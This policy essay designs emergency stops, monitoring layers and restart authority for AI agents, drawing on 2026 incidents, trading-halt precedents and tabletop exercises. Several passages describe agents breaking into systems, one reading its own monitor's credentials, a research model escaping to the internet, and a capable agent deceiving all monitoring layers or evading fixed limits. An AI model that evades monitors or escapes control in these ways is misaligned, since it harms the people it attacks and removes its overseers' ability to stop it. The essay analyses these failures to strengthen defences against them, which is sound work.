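The first obstacle is sovereignty. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. Letting only national governments issue stop orders answers part of this objection, since no foreign official could switch off an American model. But a government that has promised to act on a trigger has still given up some of its freedom not to act. Governments accept such limits when they want the same promise from a rival. The understanding on military AI suggests that this is possible between the United States and China, though neither government has had to put it in writing.

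The US and Chinese governments would also be tempted to raise false alarms for advantage if either could halt the other country's training by claiming to see a catastrophe coming. Trust is already low. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met. After the summit, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead.

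The best protection against false alarms is to keep the automatic stop small. Halting one agent for a day does its developer very little harm, so a rival has little reason to fake the evidence, whereas halting all of a country's training for months could change which country leads. The country that receives the alarm should also be able to check the evidence before it acts. But good evidence may expose a weakness in the victim's defences or a secret method of detection. Triolo thinks the incident channel will last only if both sides can protect such information.

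A country that launched an attack on purpose would not order its own agents to stop. It might call the attack an accident and promise to investigate. Pre-agreed triggers are therefore useful against accidents and private criminals, but much less useful against deliberate attacks by governments. They could still help in many cases, since the known incidents of July were accidents.

Consensus is slow as well. The US and Chinese governments confirmed their dialogue in May, announced the channel in September and still hadn't published its operating rules after the November summit. No committee of governments could negotiate a response during an attack as short as the one on Hugging Face, which is the main reason to settle the trigger beforehand. Writing the trigger will probably take years, and by then agents may behave in ways it doesn't cover, so somebody would have to keep revising the definitions.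 A technology board might be good at that. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told a panel that September's limited results may already be close to the most that the current US-China relationship allows.

Open weights are the hardest problem. Once a developer has published a model, its government can't usefully order the developer to stop, because other people can run copies. Chinese companies publish some very capable open models. Countries could instead order whoever runs the machines to stop. The largest models need many advanced chips, so a small group of countries with most of the big data centres could achieve a lot on its own. An agent's operator might still move to a country outside the group, and a smaller model can run on a laptop. Victims of those copies would mostly have to rely on their own defences.

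## The cases compared: speed, reliance and overlapping authority

The fastest stop in the cases so far took about fourteen minutes, and the slowest took more than eight days. The first table contains only recorded times and times derived from them.

| Case | Layer | Trigger | Measured stop time | Scope | Who could restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Trading firm | None that worked | About 45 minutes | One order router | The firm |
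| Citigroup, 2022 | Trading firm | A trader noticed a wrong risk figure | About 14 minutes | One basket of orders | The firm |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | National government, through the developer | Amazon reported a jailbreak | 9 hours from the first call; 4 hours 38 minutes from the order | Two models, worldwide | Commerce Department |
| Hugging Face's block, July 2026 | Victim | Alerts on its own systems | About 58 hours | Its own systems | Hugging Face |
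| OpenAI's stop, July 2026 | Developer | Agents broke into OpenAI's own systems | About 205 hours to the first runs stopped | One test, then a family of models | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Developer | A research model reached the internet | Same day; hours not published | Some training and internal use | OpenAI |

The Fable 5 times leave out detection, so they are shorter than a full stop time would be.

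Laws and exchange rules also specify times, but most of these limit how long a stop may last or how long a company has to respond.

| Rule | Layer | Trigger | Time written into the rule | Scope | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt | All US exchanges | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% | 15-minute halt | All US share trading | Ends automatically |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | A measure is "necessary and appropriate" | None for withdrawal; at least 21 days to answer before a fine | One general-purpose model on the EU market | Not stated |
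| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National authority | A risky system breaks the Act | At most 15 working days to repair or withdraw it | One AI system | Not stated |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security | A listed incident has happened | No limit on the order; 48 hours to ask for reconsideration | Service and some internal use | Not stated |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 (bill) | Commerce Department | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then 90 at a time | Training, internal use and service | Commerce, once the developer meets its conditions |
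| UK amendment NC12 (proposal) | Government minister | Compromised network and catastrophic risk | 7 days to explain the order to Parliament | A data centre or an AI system | Not stated |

Article 79, which Perez describes, is the only AI rule in the table that limits how long an operator may take to withdraw a system. The limit is fifteen working days, or three weeks, which suits a faulty product but is too long for an agent that is breaking into computers.

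The delays in the first table also had different causes. Knight's staff had no instruction to disconnect the router. Citigroup, and OpenAI in July, spent most of the time on detection. The Commerce Department spent an afternoon trying to persuade Anthropic. A law that only required a better off switch would have saved little time in any of these cases.

### One agent, two countries

Suppose a small company runs an agent on rented cloud machines in two countries, with half the work in each. The agent's program calls a frontier model through the model developer's service. One night the agent starts breaking into strangers' email accounts at a steady rate of ten an hour, and the company doesn't notice.

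accounts reached = 10 × hours until the stop

| Stopped after | Accounts reached | Who could meet this time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0 or 1 | An automatic limit at the company, the developer or the cloud provider |
| 5 hours | 50 | A developer or cloud provider with staff on call and an early alert |
| 48 hours | 480 | A national government that knows the source and has a cooperative developer |
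| 7 days | 1,680 | Two governments acting separately, if somebody has traced the agent |

At ten accounts an hour, the agent breaks into one every six minutes. A limit that counts stolen accounts would therefore usually trip too late for the five-minute stop. The limit would have to respond to an earlier sign, such as a burst of failed passwords or a connection to a site the agent had no reason to visit. A broker's order checks work in the same way.

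A person is unlikely to meet the five-minute time. OpenAI's new target of an hour to notify staff and check an alert would leave four of the five hours for the activity to surface, and it could surface in that time. In July, though, its responders needed more than five and a half hours after the alert to stop the first runs. If a government took as long as Commerce did to get from an order to a shutdown, it would have 22 minutes to find the agent, identify the developer and write the order.

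A government has a reasonable chance of acting within 48 hours. If it needed nine hours from its first call, as in June, that would leave 39 hours to trace the agent and convince officials. But reporting rules could let a developer use up all of that time. Under California's proposed 48-hour rule, a developer that knew from the first minute could lawfully wait to report until the agent had reached 480 accounts. Under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule, it could wait until the agent had reached 720. California and New York already require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but stolen email accounts probably wouldn't qualify.

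Even with a seven-day deadline, the second country is a problem because each government has to act on its own. If tracing the agent took nine days, as it did in July, both governments would miss the deadline.

Stopping half of the agent may also achieve little. Suppose the first country's cloud company suspends the account after 5 hours and the second does so after 48. If the agent's remaining half carries on at five accounts an hour:

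50 + (5 × 43) = 265 accounts

But if the agent moves all its work to the second country, it still reaches 480, and the first suspension saves nobody. The developer could do better by refusing the company's requests in both countries at once, unless the agent's program switched to another developer's model.

A steady rate of ten accounts an hour is an optimistic assumption, because an agent can use stolen accounts to reach others. If the rate doubled every day, the agent would still reach only 50 accounts in the first five hours, but it would reach 720 in 48 hours and 30,480 in a week. Slow layers therefore matter most when the damage compounds, which is also when their delays do the most harm.

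### What a second and third layer are worth

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much a layer helps. That depends mostly on whether the layers fail together. The percentages below are illustrative because nobody has measured them for AI. In this example, each of three layers misses 10% of incidents.

| How the layers are connected | Incidents that all three miss | Out of 1,000 |
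|---|---|---|
| They fail independently | 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% | 1 |
| A fifth of each layer's misses share one cause | 2% + (8% × 8% × 8%) ≈ 2% | About 20 |
| The second and third act only on the developer's report | At least 10% | At least 100 |

In the middle row, each layer misses 10% of incidents. A fifth of those misses, or 2% of incidents, have a shared cause that makes all three layers miss together. Each layer's other misses, 8%, are independent and coincide only about once in 2,000 incidents. The shared cause accounts for most of the remaining danger, so improving each layer separately hardly helps. Halving the 8% would reduce the share of incidents missed by all three layers from 2.05% to 2.01%, whereas halving the shared 2% would reduce it to 1.05%.

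In the last row, the second and third layers add nothing to detection. They may still help when a developer reports an incident but can't or won't stop it. The figure is "at least" 10% because these layers can also fail after they receive a report. The July attack was close to the case in this row.

Even a poor detector is valuable if it is independent. Suppose the developer misses 10% of incidents and a cloud provider notices only half of those. The share that gets through falls to 5%, whereas adding two flawless layers that act only when the developer alerts them would leave it at 10%.

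Independence is hard to achieve, even when different people build each layer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson (unrelated to the trading firm) in which programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Programmers with similar training made similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

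AI models have the same weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites a study in which Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Having five models vote on the answer improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. If a developer, a cloud company and a regulator all use similar models to read an agent's logs, they may all overlook the same trick.

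The middle row also assumes that the incident is accidental. A capable agent might deliberately deceive all three layers. If every deception that fooled one layer also fooled the other two, 10% of incidents would get through, even though each layer had its own monitors. AI safety still needs several protections, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues, because no single technique is dependable enough. But three protections that share a weakness may be little better than one.

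### What wrong stops cost

More layers also mean more people who can stop a system by mistake. If each of three layers wrongly stops it in 1% of months, independently of the others:

1 − (99% × 99% × 99%) ≈ 3% of months

Several layers together would produce a wrong stop about every three years, compared with one every eight years for a single layer. If real incidents occurred in one month in a hundred, about three in four stops would be mistaken. Staff who had seen that record would have some reason to ignore the next alarm.

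Requiring layers to agree reduces the mistakes but lets more incidents through. With the same illustrative figures, and independent layers:

| Who has to agree | Incidents missed | Months with a wrong stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one layer can stop the system | 0.1% | 3% |
| Two of the three must agree | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three must agree | 27% | 0.0001% |

Requiring all three to agree would be a bad rule for emergencies, because a layer that couldn't see the danger could block the other two. The choice between the first two rows should depend on what the stop interrupts. Any layer should be able to suspend an account alone, since a mistake would annoy a customer, but closing a data centre should require a second body's agreement, since a mistake may harm a hospital.

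Agreement also takes time, and in the invented case ten more accounts would be lost for each hour spent consulting. According to Perez, California's vetoed SB 1047 would instead have required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to consider whether the shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The developer wouldn't have needed a second opinion, but the assessment would have depended on the judgement of a company under pressure.

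### Narrow automatic stops at the fastest layer

The invented case and the trading cases both suggest, as a first rule, that whoever can see an agent's actions soonest should have a limit that automatically blocks those actions. Automatic blocks stopped most of Citigroup's mistaken basket, while Knight was harmed because it had no connected limit.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidents, in which systems interact too quickly for people to intervene, from incidents in which an AI system is working against its operators. For accidents, it calls for circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly. When a system is adversarial, officials should instead authorise steps one at a time and keep them in place until they have verified that the danger is over.

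Gruetzemacher would put circuit breakers at individual sites, nationally and worldwide, but thinks they are generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure because a false alarm would do so much harm. This fits the arithmetic above. The risk of false alarms also means that an automatic worldwide halt should be limited to something small, such as one agent's credentials.

At first, nobody may know whether an incident is an accident or an attack by the system. The invented agent might be following a badly written instruction, or it might be hiding from its owner. A narrow automatic stop makes sense in both cases, as long as nobody assumes that it has resolved the incident.

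An agent can stay below a fixed limit, by design or by luck. If the limit allowed five new logins an hour, an agent making four successful ones an hour would reach 672 accounts in a week without exceeding it. A stricter limit would catch this agent but would also block more ordinary work.

Gruetzemacher also wants a damaged circuit breaker to fail safe by disconnecting the system. This is a good default for an agent's internet access but a worse one for a whole building, because anyone who could damage the breaker could then cut off every customer inside. A breaker that accepts commands can be misused in the same way, so Perez wants every stop command authenticated by means the agent doesn't control.

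### Detection that doesn't depend on the developer

The second rule is that somebody above the fastest layer should be able to discover an incident without being told by the developer. RAND, an American research organisation, examined preparations for such incidents a year before the July attack. Its report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that detection relied on tests before release and on the developers' own monitoring, with limited outside checking. It added that a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

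Officials were in this position in three exercises that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the sessions, which took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet facing cyberattacks by criminals who were exploiting a fictional AI model, FlowGPT. The officials had no trustworthy way to evaluate the model, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. They also had to consider acting against the developer even though their own government had funded it.

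Somani and colleagues suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting, protected channels for whistleblowers and better tracking of computing resources. Mandatory reporting alone would leave the scheme in the last row of the reliance table. A whistleblower channel is a little more independent. A colleague who disagreed with the decision by OpenAI's on-call staff in June not to stop a suspicious run could have used one to warn someone outside. Nobody is known to have disagreed, so the channel might have made no difference.

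Victims are probably the best easily available source of evidence, because a bank or email company may see the hypothetical agent's logins before anyone else. Every large cloud provider could have a contact point for such evidence and a duty to answer within hours. Perez finds that AI law makes little use of outsiders' knowledge. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that sees a risk must suspend its own use and notify others, but it has no say in whether the system keeps running elsewhere.

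The ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, uses a more expensive form of independence. Sakharov (2026) explains in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that one system operates the detector and a separate, redundant one can override it and put the equipment into a safe state. An AI developer could likewise keep its alarm and shutdown mechanism on machines that its agents can't reach. In July, agents read credentials for OpenAI's security tool on the same systems the tool was monitoring.

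If a cloud company or regulator duplicated OpenAI's monitoring, computing costs would rise, there would be more false alarms, and more people would be able to read customers' data. Full duplication might be justified for tests of hacking ability, where the danger is high and few customers are involved, but it would be hard to defend for every chatbot.

### An order of precedence

Overlapping authority is useful when the nearest party does not respond, but it needs a rule for settling disagreements. In the United States, several agencies have a role and none clearly leads. Perez notes that a presidential order of June 2026 assigned AI security tasks to five senior officials without putting any of them in charge. None of the five was involved when the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline.

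The EU's AI Act sets an order in which parties inform each other about a danger. For instance, a deployer tells the provider and the authority, and a provider tells its distributors. Perez points out that the Act does not set the order in which they act. Nobody in the chain has to confirm that the system has stopped.

Voluntary cooperation can fill some of the gap. When the Conficker worm spread from 2008, security companies, internet registries and service providers formed a group to contain it. Perez quotes one participant as saying the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Such cooperation may be enough when everyone wants the worm gone, but it is less promising when one member would have to switch off its best-selling AI model.

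A workable order of precedence could have these parts:

- Anyone who controls a narrow stop may use it without asking.
- If two bodies disagree, the stricter stop holds for a short period.
- One named agency in each country decides on anything broader, with a second body's agreement.
- The agency contacts its counterpart abroad as soon as it learns that the agent is running there.

This would settle the conflict between the two House bills, at least at first, because neither department could immediately undo the other's stop. The drawback is that every body that can stop a system could also veto its restart. If each of three bodies has a 90% chance of answering within a week, and they decide independently, the chance that all three answer in time is about 73%. A slow agency could keep a repaired model offline by failing to answer.

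Acting without consulting others can also be a mistake. In the invented case, if the first cloud company suspended the account after five hours, the suspension would alert the agent, which would then move abroad and reach 480 accounts. If the company waited one more hour so that both cloud companies could act together, the total would be 60. So a provider should have to check whether the agent is running elsewhere, but within a strict time limit, because the other company may never reply.

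### Expiry dates and a named restart authority

Perez proposes that an emergency order lapse after a short period unless the agency renews it on fresh evidence. The order should also set the conditions for restarting and name who may certify that the developer has met them. An expiry date would have helped Anthropic in June, when the restriction had none. It also solves the problem of a slow agency, because the order ends if the agency does not renew it.

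Letting an order expire is dangerous if the AI system is still out of control. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat puts everyone back where they started. A hidden copy of an agent could wait for the order to lapse. In July, a seven-day order would have expired before OpenAI found the last version of its research model.

The two positions are compatible if different parts of a stop expire separately. In the invented case, the company's cloud account could reopen after a few days unless officials renewed the suspension, while the agent's stolen credentials would stay cancelled permanently. Gruetzemacher also suggests bringing systems back in a "safe mode" for diagnosis, though customers may then have only limited service for days after the danger has gone.

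According to Perez, some researchers propose controls inside chips that stop the machine unless someone periodically renews its permission to run. An escaped agent would then lose its compute even if nobody found it. But whoever issued the renewals would have power over every user of those chips, and a lapse by the issuer could stop thousands of harmless systems at once.

A restart needs its own check because a repair may fix the visible fault but not its cause, as happened when OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July. Sakharov argues that operators have to consider the change from one state to another as well as the states. The 2008 electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, occurred during powering tests and released helium much faster than the highest rate judged credible in an earlier risk analysis. Engineers therefore had to revise the analysis as well as the equipment. A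 restart authority for AI should similarly ask which of the developer's assumptions had failed.

The authority to lift a stop should depend on the size of the stop. An automatic limit on one agent can reset itself, or the deployer can reset it, because requiring an inspector for each reset would encourage companies to loosen their limits. After an escape, the developer should need an outside evaluator's approval to restart. The agency could lift a government order on a technical body's advice. It would be better if that body didn't answer to the same minister as the agency, whereas CAISI did in June.

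This rule would do the most harm of the six if it discouraged developers from stopping at all. A deadline would reduce their fear of an endless review, and the FRONTIER Act's 14-day limit for answering a developer's request is a sensible starting point. A full investigation may take longer, so the evaluator might have to approve a limited restart before finishing it.

### Joint drills

The last rule is to practise. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for treating a loss of control as an emergency, and recommended that developers write escalation procedures and test them in regular exercises. Shamir and colleagues report that officials in the European exercises also lacked agreed triggers, and so spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also found international negotiation too slow for the crisis.

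RAND has run similar exercises for the United States. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants acted as the president's senior national security advisers. Such exercises are good practice for making decisions but less useful for testing whether those decisions can be carried out, because officials at a table can't discover, for example, that a cloud company's emergency number is out of date.

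RAND's *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* recommends more rigorous joint exercises between public bodies and companies. For AI, the developer, the cloud providers and the government could release a harmless test agent on rented machines in two countries and try to stop it. They should time detection, decision and execution separately, because a fast total can hide a slow stage. Microsoft already asks its developers, in its 2022 standard for AI products, to record how long a rollback takes to reach every place where the product runs, and a drill could check that figure.

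A drill's value depends on who takes part. Perez wants every company needed to stop an agent to agree to a binding interruption plan before the agent goes into service. For the hypothetical agent, that means at least the deployer, the developer and two cloud companies. Small firms would find this burdensome, so standard plans from the cloud providers would probably work better than asking each customer to write one.

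Live drills interrupt real work and may show an attacker where the defences are weak. Limiting them to a small part of the service reduces the disruption but may miss problems that appear only at full scale. Publishing the drill times but not the technical details would let outsiders compare companies without revealing much.

Some drills should also begin after the usual stops no longer work. In the second half of the European exercises, an equally capable model with published weights appeared, and the government could no longer end the crisis through its influence over the first developer. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* predicts similar difficulty once an AI system has spread from data centres to personal computers. In either situation, participants would have to practise protecting hospitals, banks and email companies from an agent that nobody could switch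 off.
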